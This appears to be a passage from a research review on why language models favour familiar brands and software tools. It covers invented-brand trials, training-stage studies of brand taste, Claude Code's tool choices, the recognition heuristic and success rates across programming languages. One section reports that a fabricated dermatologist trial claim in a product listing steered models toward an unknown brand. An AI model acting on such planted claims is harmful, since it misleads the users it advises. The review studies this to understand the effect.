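The percentages are the invented brand's share of wins. To win half the time, the invented brand needed an estimated lead of 0.07 stars against Duracell and 0.13 against Anker. The pattern is therefore not limited to skincare, although all three categories are cheap consumer goods with star ratings.

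### Invented evidence

If a model drops a familiar name as soon as it is given a reason to, a false reason may also work. Chu and Hou tested this by making the specifications identical again and adding a line of marketing text to the invented brand's description. One version said that dermatologists had helped develop the product and cited a nonexistent peer-reviewed trial with 120 participants as confirming its effects.

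| Added text | Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and trial claims | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% |
| Popularity with other users | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% |
| Comparison with dearer products | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% |
| Limited stock | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% |
| Warning of damage without it | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% |

Without added text, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. Text that resembled evidence worked much better than sales pressure. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that popularity claims made models recommend a product more often, while scarcity claims made them recommend it less often.

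Chu and Hou calculate that the trial claim was worth as much as an extra 0.17 stars. Again, the models differed too much for that figure to describe each of them. Claude chose the invented brand 55% of the time with the fictitious trial claim, but at most 42.5% of the time with a rating advantage, so for Claude the claim has no equivalent in stars. Claude's caution also varied with the claim. A more extravagant one, involving a Stanford laboratory and an award, reduced the invented brand's wins to 8.8% with Claude but raised them to 92.5% with GPT-4o-mini.

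The models had no way to check the claim, and the prompt gave them no reason to doubt it. A person who trusted the listing might reasonably have chosen the same product, so the experiment doesn't show that models are unusually gullible. It does show that a seller can displace an established brand with little effort. If new information easily overrides a model's preference for familiar brands, that preference offers little protection against false claims.

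This advantage largely disappears when rivals make the same claim. Chu and Hou again used lists of ten and gave the trial claim to one, three, six or all nine invented brands, while the real brand kept its plain description.

| Invented brands with the claim | Real brand chosen: Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% |
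| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% |

A brand won 80.2% of the time when it alone had the claim, but when all nine had it, they won a combined 6.2%, or about 0.7% each. Still, in 1,414 trials where some invented brands had the claim and others did not, none of those without it won. Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by an action that leaves them all worse off if everyone takes it.

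Chu and Hou explain the real brand's recovery by saying that a claim shared by every rival no longer distinguishes them, so the model falls back on the familiar name. This doesn't quite follow from the tie-breaker account. The nine rivals were tied with each other, but the real brand was the only product without evidence, so a model that put evidence first should still have rejected it. Perhaps repeating the same sentence in nine listings made the claim look like boilerplate. Or the models may favour whichever product stands out, and only the real brand's description was now different. Testing a list of ten invented brands, nine of them with the claim, would help to separate these explanations, but Chu and Hou did not do this.

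Other cues can also behave like tie-breakers. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in a simulated shop and added a short persuasive line, such as an expert endorsement or a special offer, to one product in each pair. For GPT-5, such a line raised a product's chance of selection by 13 percentage points when the products differed in rating and price, 22 points when their ratings matched, and 53 points when both rating and price matched.

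### Unknown names and lesser-known ones

Most real newcomers are less obscure than a made-up brand. The models might have been avoiding names they had never seen, in which case the 670 wins are weak evidence of how a famous brand fares against a lesser-known real one.

Chu and Hou reply that a strong distrust of unknown names would take a large advantage to overcome, whereas a small advantage was enough. They also point out that Anker was harder to displace than Duracell, although both faced invented rivals. The first point rules out a strong distrust but not a weak one. A model that avoids unknown names only when everything else is equal would produce the same results as one that favours known names only in that case. The difference between Anker and Duracell could also come from the products, since a model may give ratings and prices less weight for cables than for batteries.

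The experiments suggest that the models only had to know the real brand, and that it did not have to be especially famous. When asked in Chinese for their top five sunscreen brands, the models included EltaMD in at most 20% of their lists, yet it still won every Chinese trial against the invented names. The experiments therefore show what happens when a known name competes with an unknown one, but not how much advantage the most popular library for a job has over, say, the fifth most popular. Being well known also doesn't guarantee a mention. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found that six models often left out large, established brands when asked only about a product category, and that describing the shopper's needs could bring them back.

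The products were also not fully tied. A model may have learned that the CeraVe moisturiser exists, has many satisfied users and suits oily skin, but it can't have learned any of this about PureGlow Essence. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their measure of brand covers everything a model learned about the brand in training, and that they did not separate the name from that knowledge.

### How much of the choice the facts explain

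Chu and Hou also had the models rank lists of ten products, and calculated how much of the variation in rank came from each factor. Product data such as rating and price accounted for 82.4%, position in the list for 6.5% and brand for 1.2%. These shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied the product data, so they don't settle whether product data generally matters more than brand.

| Product data | Real brand's average rank | Invented brand's average rank |
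|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium quality | 1.50 | 5.62 |
| Low quality | 9.61 | 9.98 |

Moving a product from high to low quality took it from the top of the list to the bottom, which left little variation for the name to explain. At medium quality, the real brand ranked about four places higher. If Chu and Hou had tested only medium-quality products, product data would have explained none of the variation and brand much of it. The 82.4% figure depends on their mix of products and would not apply to a market where most serious options are about equally good.

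Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, asked GPT-4o to pick the best job candidate, who met all three of the employer's criteria. When the other candidates met two, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, but adding an invented degree from MIT or job at Google to a weaker candidate reduced this to 78%. When the others met only one criterion, its accuracy was 98% with or without the false background. The impressive name lowered accuracy when the candidates were close, even though they were not tied on the stated criteria.

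### Options without neat ratings

In Chu and Hou's head-to-head trials, the products differed only in name and one item of product data. Their published prompt for such trials also told the model to decide by description, price, rating and number of reviews. Under those conditions, even a rating difference of a tenth of a star is easy to detect.

A ratings lead has much less effect when several things vary at once. Allouah and colleagues randomly changed the prices, ratings, review counts, positions and labels of eight real listings. An extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 15.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, 16.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.3% with GPT-4.1. These increases multiply its odds by between 1.6 and 2.3. In Chu and Hou's trials, the same lead multiplied the invented brand's odds by about 28. At the lower rates, a newcomer with a 6% share would need a lead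 of between 0.3 and 0.6 stars to match its rival. The comparison is rough because the models and products differ, but it suggests that the estimate of 0.075 stars is far too low for an ordinary shop page.

Even so, a famous name was not enough to get a product chosen in that shop. None of the three models ever chose the Amazon Basics stapler when the listings kept their real details.

Cherep and colleagues found that 14 of their 17 models strongly favoured the higher-rated product, but they also cite earlier research that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality. A model that passes over a familiar name for a higher-rated product is therefore responding to information, but may not be choosing the better product.

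Software libraries and programming languages rarely come with comparable scores. The tie-breaker account predicts that a stated requirement, such as low latency, would outweigh Python's familiarity. In the trading-platform test by Twist and colleagues, the requirement mostly failed to do so until an added instruction made models compare languages. Facts that the model compares may easily outweigh a known name, but the model can still choose that name by default if nothing prompts a comparison.

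Many assistants also search for options before the model chooses, and the search may not favour familiar names. Chu and Hou built a simple search that ranked the ten products by how closely their descriptions matched the request. The real brand ranked 8.5th on average. When the search gave the model only the top five and no brand made special claims, the real brand never reached the model in 179 trials. When the model received all ten, it chose the real brand in all 180 trials.

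### Global and local brands

An older study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), suggests that a name does more than break ties. GPT-4o and three small open models filled gaps in sentences. Some sentences named a brand, such as one about shoes from "Nike (a global brand)", and the models chose a positive, negative or neutral word. Others included the word, and the models chose the brand. All four models tended to link good qualities with global brands and bad ones with local brands, though the link was often weak, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.49.

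If a model associates global brands with better quality, the name could affect how it interprets a vague description, even when the options are not tied. The study can't show whether this happens, because the models completed sentences that gave no information about the products except the brand. The name would also matter in that situation if it only settled ties.

The models had evidently also learned an association with the labels "global brand" and "local brand", so familiarity with particular names was not the whole cause. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues replaced the names with these labels, the link generally became stronger. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.39 when the model chose the word and from 0.06 to 0.57 when it chose the brand.

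The preference could also reverse. When the prompt named the user's country and said that a global and a local brand cost the same, GPT-4o recommended the local one 75% of the time, Llama-3-8B 85% and Mistral-7B 76%. Gemma-7B still recommended the global brand 77% of the time, and for electronics GPT-4o did so in 98% of cases. The language of the question can have a similar effect. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), an AI search service named an Estonian supplier in all six runs when asked in Estonian and in none of the six when asked in English.

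## The view that recommendations follow a learned taste rather than fame

The skincare experiments set one known brand against names absent from the models' training data. In most real choices, all the serious candidates are familiar to the model, and it often recommends one that isn't the best known. Models mostly answer Chrome when asked to name a web browser, but Firefox when asked to recommend one. On this view, models learn a taste in training, or a sense of what a good adviser would recommend, and choose among familiar options accordingly.

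### Naming a brand and recommending one

The main evidence comes from Parikh, who put four questions to 102 models in autumn 2026. The questions covered 42 categories of brand, from soda to cloud providers. For running shoes, they were:

- **Name:** "Name a running shoe brand."
- **Choose:** "Choose a running shoe brand."
- **Recommend:** "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?"
- **Recommend, then pick:** the same request for a recommendation, followed by "Which one would you pick?"

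The first three also required the model to reply with the name only. In the last, the model could recommend several brands before it picked one. The table shows how often the most common answer across all models differed from the brand they named most often, and how often each model gave its own default, the brand that model named most often.

| Question | Answers that matched the model's own default | Categories, out of 42, where the most common answer changed |
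|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

By the last question, DuckDuckGo had replaced Google, Signal had replaced WhatsApp, Brooks had replaced Nike, and Asana had replaced Trello, another project management tool. Chance does not explain these changes, because both halves of the naming runs produced the same top brand in every category.

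The models' famous default brands lost most of their advantage in the fall from 89% to 31%, but the models did not avoid them. Before the final pick, a model had usually listed about four brands. Its default was on the list 83% of the time, and the model picked it in 37% of those cases, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list. Random draws would therefore have picked the default about 25% of the time overall, not far below the 31% that Parikh observed.

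Random drawing does not explain why different models chose the same replacement. For each of the three later questions, the most common brand in a category made up between 60% and 69% of answers on average, compared with 76% for naming. For each of the 12 labs with at least three models in the study, the most common brand among the lab's models changed between naming and the final pick in 55% to 74% of categories.

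Parikh describes the named brands as market leaders and the picked ones as mostly niche and specialist. That fits the coffee roaster Stumptown, which replaced Starbucks, but it fits poorly where Apple replaced Dell for laptops, Sony replaced Canon for cameras and Hyundai replaced Tesla for electric cars. The study has no separate measure of popularity, such as sales or page views, so it cannot show how much less popular the picks were. All of them were well enough known for many models to suggest them unprompted.

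In the remaining 16 categories, which include cloud providers, the most-named brand was also the final pick, so fame and taste can favor the same brand. Still, a test that asks models to name a tool may not predict which tool they recommend.

### Where in training the taste appears

To find out when models acquire these preferences, Parikh studied Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B, three open models whose makers had released a copy from every stage of training. The B stands for billions of parameters.

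A model that has only been pretrained cannot respond to a request for advice, but it can complete a sentence. At this stage, Tulu completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had therefore already led the model to associate Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known.

Parikh then gave every stage the same kind of list, containing the brand that the 102 models named, the brand they picked and a third they also recommended. Parikh asked which one the model would pick and started its reply with "I'd pick", so that the next words had to be a brand. The table gives the probability of the picked brand relative to the named one, averaged over both list orders and the 26 categories where the two differ.

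| Model | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Change at preference training (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

Instruction tuning made little difference, but preference training moved all three models towards the picked brand. The final stage, reinforcement learning, barely changed the probabilities.

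The amount of reward needed for such a shift is small. Tulu went from 58% to 69%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. In the formula for preference training given earlier, with β at 0.05, a reward gap of only 0.024 between the two brands would do that. (This treats the average as a single choice, so it is only a rough guide.)

But the training data hardly ever compared the brands. Parikh looked for requests for advice in the 26 categories among 260,000 pairs of answers used to train the OLMo models. The better answer led with the picked brand three times and the worse answer did so once. The instruction-tuning examples contained some brand recommendations, but these favoured the famous name, by 43 to 8 for OLMo and 16 to 2 for Tulu. Copying these examples would have moved the models towards the market leaders.

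The most likely explanation is that the models learned something general about good answers and applied it to brands. The shift also appears in choices that don't involve brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, its probability of picking pesto rose from 5% after pretraining to 27% after instruction tuning and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the other AI models that determine which answers count as better in preference training, but the evidence is thin. GPT-4o had rated the answers used in Tulu's preference training. In categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu originally recommended most, the training moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by 8 points, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14. The test used a later version of GPT-4o than the one that had rated the answers. A similar test on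 the OLMo models, with Qwen 3 32B as the supposed teacher, found no clear movement. That test was weaker because Qwen had written the better answer in only half of the OLMo pairs.

The study also risks circularity because it chose its target brands by looking at what finished models pick. Parikh therefore checked every brand in all 42 categories. Preference training tended to raise brands that had been less obvious to the model, but the correlations were only −0.14 to −0.23, so obscurity by itself accounts for about 2% to 5% of the variation.

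The timing is uncertain for one model. When Parikh had OLMo 3 7B generate its picks from its own earlier lists, instead of reading off the probabilities, the picked brand's share went from 34% to 36% at preference training and then to 42% at reinforcement learning. The other two models moved at preference training on both measures. All three come from one lab and share much of their training recipe. A fourth model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, rose from 58% to 79% between pretraining and its final version, but its makers released no copies from the stages in between. The questions were also short and included nothing about the user, so a runner who described an injury or a budget might get quite different advice.

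Naming seems to develop at a different stage. In the census of one-word answers, Parikh found that instruction tuning moved models the most towards the answers other models give. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common one rose from 23% to 54% at that stage, then only to 58% at preference training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer at all.

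Word choice can also reflect a learned taste. The 105 models in the census produced "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word", although it ranked 113th in general frequency among the 122 words they produced. OLMo 3.1 32B never produced it after pretraining, produced it 14% of the time after instruction tuning, and produced it less often at each later stage. Preference training is therefore not the source of every such preference.

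### What Claude Code chose

Choosing software is very different from choosing a brand of shoe or beer, because the user often needs a tool that fits existing code. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can install a tool and write the code that uses it. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using open requests such as "add user authentication" that didn't name a tool.

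The agent worked in four small starter projects: a web application, a Python service, a browser-only application and a command-line tool. Together, the projects covered 20 categories of tool, though not every category applied to every project. Five wordings per category, three runs and three models produced 2,430 responses. Ong and Vikati identified one main choice in 2,073 of them. In most of the others, the agent asked the user a question, requested permission or mentioned no tool.

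GitHub Actions, which runs automated checks on code, took 94% of the choices in its category. Stripe took 91% for payments, and shadcn/ui, a set of ready-made interface components, took 90%. Other widely used tools did badly.

| Job | Well-known tool | Times chosen | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing an application's data in the browser | Redux | 0 of 88 | Zustand, 57 |
| Testing | Jest | 7 of 171 | Vitest, 101 |
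| Sending email | SendGrid | 7 of 102 | Resend, 64 |
| Database | MongoDB | 0 of 125 | PostgreSQL, 73 |
| Handling requests to a server | Express | 0 of 119 | TanStack Query, 47 |

Redux is the strongest evidence for this view. In two projects where Redux would have worked, the models mentioned it 23 times without recommending it, so it was clearly within their knowledge. They offered it as a second choice only twice.

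The result for Express is much weaker evidence for this view. Express is a JavaScript framework for building servers, and one of the three projects in that category already used FastAPI, a Python framework. Another used Next.js, which has its own way of handling requests. Only the third, a browser application with no server, had an obvious place for Express. PostgreSQL, the alternative to MongoDB, is also well known.

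In many responses, the agent wrote the feature itself instead of choosing a product. Custom code made up 252 of the 2,073 choices, or 12%, more than any single tool. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* reports that custom code was the top choice in 12 of 20 categories, but the study's own tables show that it appeared in 12 and led in only three: feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on and off) with 69%, authentication with 48%, and real-time updates with 21%. A manual check of 50 responses labelled as custom code found that about a fifth were ambiguous.

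Custom code became more common in newer models. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) reported that, on the same prompts, custom code made up 21.4% of Claude Fable 5's choices, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. For caching (keeping recent results in memory for reuse), Fable 5 wrote its own code in 16 of 28 cases. All 16 responses named Redis, the best-known caching product, as a later replacement. One explained that the project ran as a single process and did not need Redis yet, which is a reason based on fitness and does not require a special taste to explain.

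Twist and colleagues could hardly have observed models choosing to write custom code, because their main library prompt required an external library. But exposure may also influence this behaviour. Ong and Vikati suggest that models write so much custom code partly because their training text contains a lot of code that developers wrote from scratch.

Coding agents still use familiar libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that NumPy and pandas were among the most common Python imports in code changes that agents had submitted to software projects. Many projects already use these libraries, so the imports may reflect the surrounding code as much as the agents' preferences.

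### How far to trust the Claude Code results

The study comes from Amplifying (2026), a firm that sells developer-tool companies measurements of when coding agents choose their products and advice on improving the results. It therefore has a commercial interest in agents' choices looking important, surprising and open to influence. The inflated claim about custom code serves that interest. However, the firm published the prompts, responses and analysis code, so others can check the counts.

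The measurement has weaknesses too. Claude Code itself extracted the main choice from each response, and a manual check of 50 found about 85% accuracy. Such errors could easily change a tool's share by a few percentage points, but they would not turn a common choice into zero out of 88. The study also does not systematically measure how widely developers use each tool, so "well-known" in the table is based on general reputation.

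Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate quality from frequency in the training text. For example, Claude Code may pass over Redux because Zustand suits small new projects, or because recent tutorials favour Zustand.

They lean towards attributing the choices to recent writing, because newer models chose newer tools. In the web application, Sonnet 4.5 used Prisma, a database library from 2019, in 79% of cases and its 2022 rival Drizzle in 21%. Opus 4.6 used Drizzle every time. Each model gave at most 15 responses here, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

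However, Amplifying later listed the same training cutoff, August 2025, for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so access to newer text cannot fully explain the switch. The two models may have trained on different mixtures of text, or later stages of training may have changed their preferences. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, two newer models that share a cutoff, agreed on whether to use custom code or a product on 95% of prompts, but chose the same specific tool on only 80%.

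A shared taste across companies is less evident here than in Parikh's brand categories. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (Ong, 2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's agent, Codex, on 12 further categories. Both agents made the same choice most often in seven of them, but in six of those seven the choice was custom code. Grafana, for collecting logs, was the only product that led for both.

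### Popular with everyone or popular with advisers

These results refute the simplest form of popularity bias, in which a model recommends whatever is most famous. Models may still have a narrower popularity bias and recommend whatever is most popular among people who write advice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nike accounts for 60% of all mentions of running shoe brands in a model's training text and Brooks for 10%. In posts where a runner recommends a shoe, Nike accounts for 15% and Brooks for 40%. A model that followed these frequencies would mention Nike six times as often as Brooks but recommend Brooks over Nike by 8 to 3. Its recommendations would look like refined taste, but they would still follow popularity, measured among the smaller group of runners who recommend shoes.

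The results from pretraining fit this account well. For Tulu, replacing "name" with "recommend" multiplied the odds of the picked brand against the named one by about 6 after pretraining and by about 12 after preference training. On the logarithmic scale that Parikh uses, roughly 70% of the final effect was present before preference training taught the model which answers were better. Preference training may have added the rest by making the model treat such questions more like requests for expert advice. It may also have added a separate tendency to favor options that sound discerning, such as pesto.

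The relevant group of writers also seems to change with the language of the question. *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) asked the Chinese model GLM-5.2 for a service to send text messages. The model most often chose the American company Twilio when asked in English and Alibaba's service when asked in Chinese. It may have reasonably guessed that the user was in China, where foreign services can be hard to use, but popularity among Chinese developers would produce the same answer.

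Counting how often each option appears in training text would help test this view, provided the count separated recommendations from passing mentions. If advice posts recommended Brooks and Firefox as often as the finished models do, a separate taste would explain little. For software, the comparison should use the tools that developers choose for new projects, because total downloads also reflect old projects that nobody has rewritten. If half of new projects used Drizzle and a model chose it every time, the model would be exaggerating a recent trend. If the model regularly chose a tool that was neither a common choice for new projects nor commonly recommended in advice posts, popularity would be a poor explanation.

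Invented products allow a cleaner test because a model has not seen them before. An experimenter could give two of them identical specifications and describe one as the market leader and the other as a small specialist's product. If a model consistently chose the specialist's product, that would show a taste for that kind of option. Chu and Hou's results give some reason to doubt that models dislike popularity itself, because models chose an invented brand much more often when its description claimed that other users favoured it.

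To test whether the taste comes from preference training, researchers could repeat that training on the same pretrained model with different judges. If the recommended brand changed with the judge, the taste would come from preference training. If every version still moved from Chrome to Firefox, the taste would more likely come from pretraining or from something all the judges share. Neither result would show whether Firefox was the better recommendation, which depends on what the user needs.

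## The view that the well-known option is often the right default

Users often say little about what they need, so a model that answers anyway has to choose on other grounds. On this view, the well-known option is usually a sound choice in such cases. Its popularity is some evidence of quality, and models write better code for technologies they know well. That coding advantage can favour the familiar option even when a rival is the better product.

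### What a large following indicates

A library with many users has practical advantages. Someone has probably already run into any given problem and posted the solution. Maintainers hear about bugs sooner, companies that depend on the library have a reason to fund it, and a new colleague may already know it. A developer can't easily check all this for every candidate, but can look up its download count.

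Researchers sometimes make the same inference. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) needed less common Python libraries for an experiment in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, but they still chose ones with some following on GitHub because they took popularity as a sign of reasonable code and documentation.

These advantages probably level off as a library gains users. A library with 50,000 users may have answers to nearly as many common questions as one with five million. Popularity is therefore more useful for distinguishing a supported library from an abandoned one than for ranking two large ones.

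### Betting on the name one recognises

Psychologists have studied a simple version of this bet. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, asked roughly a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego, but all of the Germans did. Every German had heard of San Diego, while about half had never heard of San Antonio.

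Goldstein and Gigerenzer call the underlying rule the recognition heuristic. If you recognise only one of two objects, you infer that it scores higher on whatever you are estimating. The rule's accuracy, which they call recognition validity, is the share of such pairs in which the recognised object does score higher, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among 20 residents of Berlin, the average validity was 0.95 for the populations of large Indian cities and 0.64 for the sizes of seas.

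The rule can even make partial ignorance an advantage. Suppose a student compares the populations of 100 cities, two at a time, and recognises 50 of them. Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 contain one recognised city, 1,225 contain two and 1,225 contain none. If the student is right 80% of the time when picking the only recognised city, 60% when using further knowledge to choose between two recognised cities and 50% when guessing, they get 68% of the pairs right. Another student who recognises all 100 cities can't use the rule, has to rely on further knowledge for every pair and gets only 60% right.

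The rule works when something links fame to the quality in question. Goldstein and Gigerenzer found that the number of *Chicago Tribune* articles about a German city had a correlation of 0.70 with its population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised it. The correlation between recognition and population was lower, at 0.60. Software libraries become known through tutorials and forum posts, so fame is a good guide only if people write more about better libraries.

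An option's popularity doesn't always reflect its quality. A company can pay for advertising instead of improving its product. A software library can become famous because of a security hole, and a very good library may be too new for anyone to have written about it.

People can also rely on recognition even when they have better information. Goldstein and Gigerenzer taught 21 students that German cities with a top-league football team tend to be larger, and that certain well-known cities had no team. When the students compared those cities with ones they had never heard of, they judged the recognised city larger in 273 of 296 cases, although what they had learned favoured the other one. The unrecognised city was in fact larger in half the pairs, so recognition did not help. A model that writes a low-latency trading platform in Python may be making a similar mistake.

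People seem to adjust their reliance on recognition to some extent. In *The recognition heuristic*, a review of later experiments, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) conclude that people follow recognition more often where it is a better guide.

The heuristic supports only part of the case for popular software. It fits Chu and Hou's trials, in which models chose between a real brand and invented ones. But it does not apply to Flask and FastAPI, because models recognise both. Defending Flask because it is famous requires the further claim that the library people write about more is usually better. Goldstein and Gigerenzer did not test this, since they treat recognition as all or nothing. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* (2022) also questions whether experiments on city sizes tell us much about novel decisions under real uncertainty. Choosing a library is often such a decision,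 because the right answer can't be looked up as a city's population can.

### Success rates in popular and niche languages

The other argument for the familiar option is specific to models. A developer who asks a model for code depends on the model's ability to write it, so an excellent library may be a poor choice if the model keeps using it incorrectly.

Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in a paper titled *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of the rich to get richer. They asked five models to solve 3,011 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles with an automatic judge, in each of nine programming languages. The table shows how often the judge accepted a model's first submission in six of those languages.

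| Model | Python | C++ | Go | Rust | Erlang | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 79% | 77% | 71% | 24% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 69% | 50% | 52% | 1% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63% | 64% | 56% | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 42% | 39% | 24% | 1% | 2% |
| Qwen3-Turbo | 37% | 30% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

The penalty for using a less popular language varies widely. Gu and colleagues counted about 185,000 Python projects on GitHub with more than 100 stars, 45,000 in Go, 38,000 in Rust, 1,200 in Erlang and 450 in Racket. DeepSeek-V3 scored three percentage points lower in Go than in Python, although Go had only a quarter as many projects. It scored 47 points lower in Erlang than in Rust. The results give a strong reason to avoid languages with very little public code, but a much weaker one to prefer Python to every less popular language.

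Gu and colleagues also report an average gap of 44.8 points between popular and less popular languages for DeepSeek-V3, but averaging their results for each language gives only 28 points.

Some of the lowest figures may have a more mundane cause. Of Qwen3-Turbo's 3,011 Rust programs, 2,915 failed to compile, although the model solved a third of the problems in Go. One recurring fault, perhaps in the format of the answers, could explain most of those failures. The models may also have reproduced memorized solutions to older puzzles, and published solutions are presumably more common in Python than in Racket. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so the gaps may be quite different for current models.

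Gu and colleagues tested frameworks by asking coding tools that ran Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 to build 17 small applications, such as a cinema booking system, in each of six combinations of frameworks. The experimenter helped only by pasting error messages back into the chat. The tools produced most of the applications in Django and two other established combinations, often within three attempts. Applications in Svelte with FastAPI, or in SolidJS with Actix (a Rust framework), often took more than five attempts or never worked.

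The number of questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow fits this result better than GitHub stars do. Django had over 100,000 questions and FastAPI had over 20,000, although FastAPI had slightly more stars. This suggests that exposure matters more than popularity, but six combinations are too few to settle it, and they differ in other ways too.

Gu and colleagues say that the models favoured Python and JavaScript even where Go or Rust would suit the task better. Results from their published prompts can't show this, because the prompts required the model to use exactly the languages or frameworks listed. The study therefore measures how well models write code rather than which technologies they choose.

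### When a familiar library beats a better one

A model's skill with a library can matter more than the library's quality. Suppose working code is worth 10 to a project if it uses a familiar library and 12 if it uses a better one, while code that fails is worth nothing. If the model succeeds 80% of the time with the familiar library and 50% of the time with the better one, the expected value is 8 with the familiar library and 6 with the better one.

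| Choice | Value if it works | Chance of working | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar library | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Better library | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Better library, after reading its documentation | 12 | 75% | 9 |

At first, the familiar library is the right choice even though everyone agrees that the other is better. If reading the documentation raises the model's success rate with the better library to 75%, that library becomes the right choice. The break-even rate is about 67%, since 12 × 0.67 is about 8. Reading also takes time, and if that time is worth more than 1 to the user, the familiar library is the right choice again.

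The LeetCode results give a rough idea of how much better a less familiar language has to be to justify choosing it. For DeepSeek-V3, a working Rust program would have to be worth about 12% more than a working Python one, and a working Erlang program more than three times as much. Many projects that need speed would gain that much from using Rust, but few would gain enough from using Erlang.

This defence does little to justify using Python for the trading platform in the study by Twist and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote the platform in Python every time, yet its success rate on the puzzles was almost the same in Python (42.0%) as in C++ (41.7%). A trading platform is very different from a puzzle, so the model may have been worse at writing one in C++, but the puzzle results show no gap large enough to justify Python.

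The calculation also changes if the developer can try again. Suppose each attempt reduces the final value by c, attempts are independent, and the developer continues until the code works. The familiar library takes 1.25 attempts on average and the better one takes 2, so their expected values are 10 − 1.25c and 12 − 2c. The better library is the right choice if c is less than about 2.7. That may well be the case for a developer with a free afternoon, but probably not for one with a demonstration in an hour.

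### An advantage that confirms itself

Critics can object that this argument is circular. Models write good Django code largely because their training text contains so much of it. If they recommend Django for that reason, developers publish more Django code, and the next models get even better at writing it. A familiar library can therefore stay ahead even if it was never better than the alternatives.

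Gu and colleagues describe such a feedback loop, but they did not measure whether developers changed what they used. They acknowledge they can't separate the effect of AI from advantages that popular technologies already had.

Even so, a user with a deadline needs to know how often the model's code works today, and 80% is better than 50% whatever caused the gap. A developer who picks the less familiar library to keep the market diverse deals with any failure alone, while everyone shares the benefit. The objection is therefore a good reason for model makers to improve support for lesser-known tools, but it gives an individual developer little reason to choose them.

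The loop weakens the argument from popularity more, since fame that comes from earlier recommendations is weaker evidence of quality. Goldstein and Gigerenzer observed something similar in a small experiment. They showed 16 residents of Munich the same American city names over four weekly sessions, so the names became familiar through repetition alone, which had nothing to do with the cities' populations. By the end, when participants compared a name they had first seen in the experiment with a completely new one, they judged the repeated name to be the larger city 74% of the time. Their accuracy on repeated questions from the first session fell from 74.8% to 71.3%.

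### How far documentation closes the gap

Models have less reason to default to the familiar option if documentation can make up for their lack of exposure to the alternatives. Chen and colleagues tested this with four less common Python libraries. One was Polars, which appeared in about 43,000 Python files on GitHub, compared with 5.3 million for pandas. The models had to fill in a missing line of code, given the lines before it and the expected output. Adding documentation to the prompt improved their performance by 83% to 220%.

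Most of the gain came from code examples. According to *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026), accuracy in Chen and colleagues' study was between 0.66 and 0.82 with full documentation, but between 0.22 and 0.39 without the examples. These gains are close to a best case because the researchers built each task from an example in the documentation and left that example in the text the model could consult, so the model sometimes only had to find and copy the answer.

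*To See is Not to Master* (2026) reports a harder test that uses private libraries. Adding examples of their use to the prompt improved the results on all 16 measures, but a model trained on the library being tested did better still on all 16, without seeing any examples or documentation.

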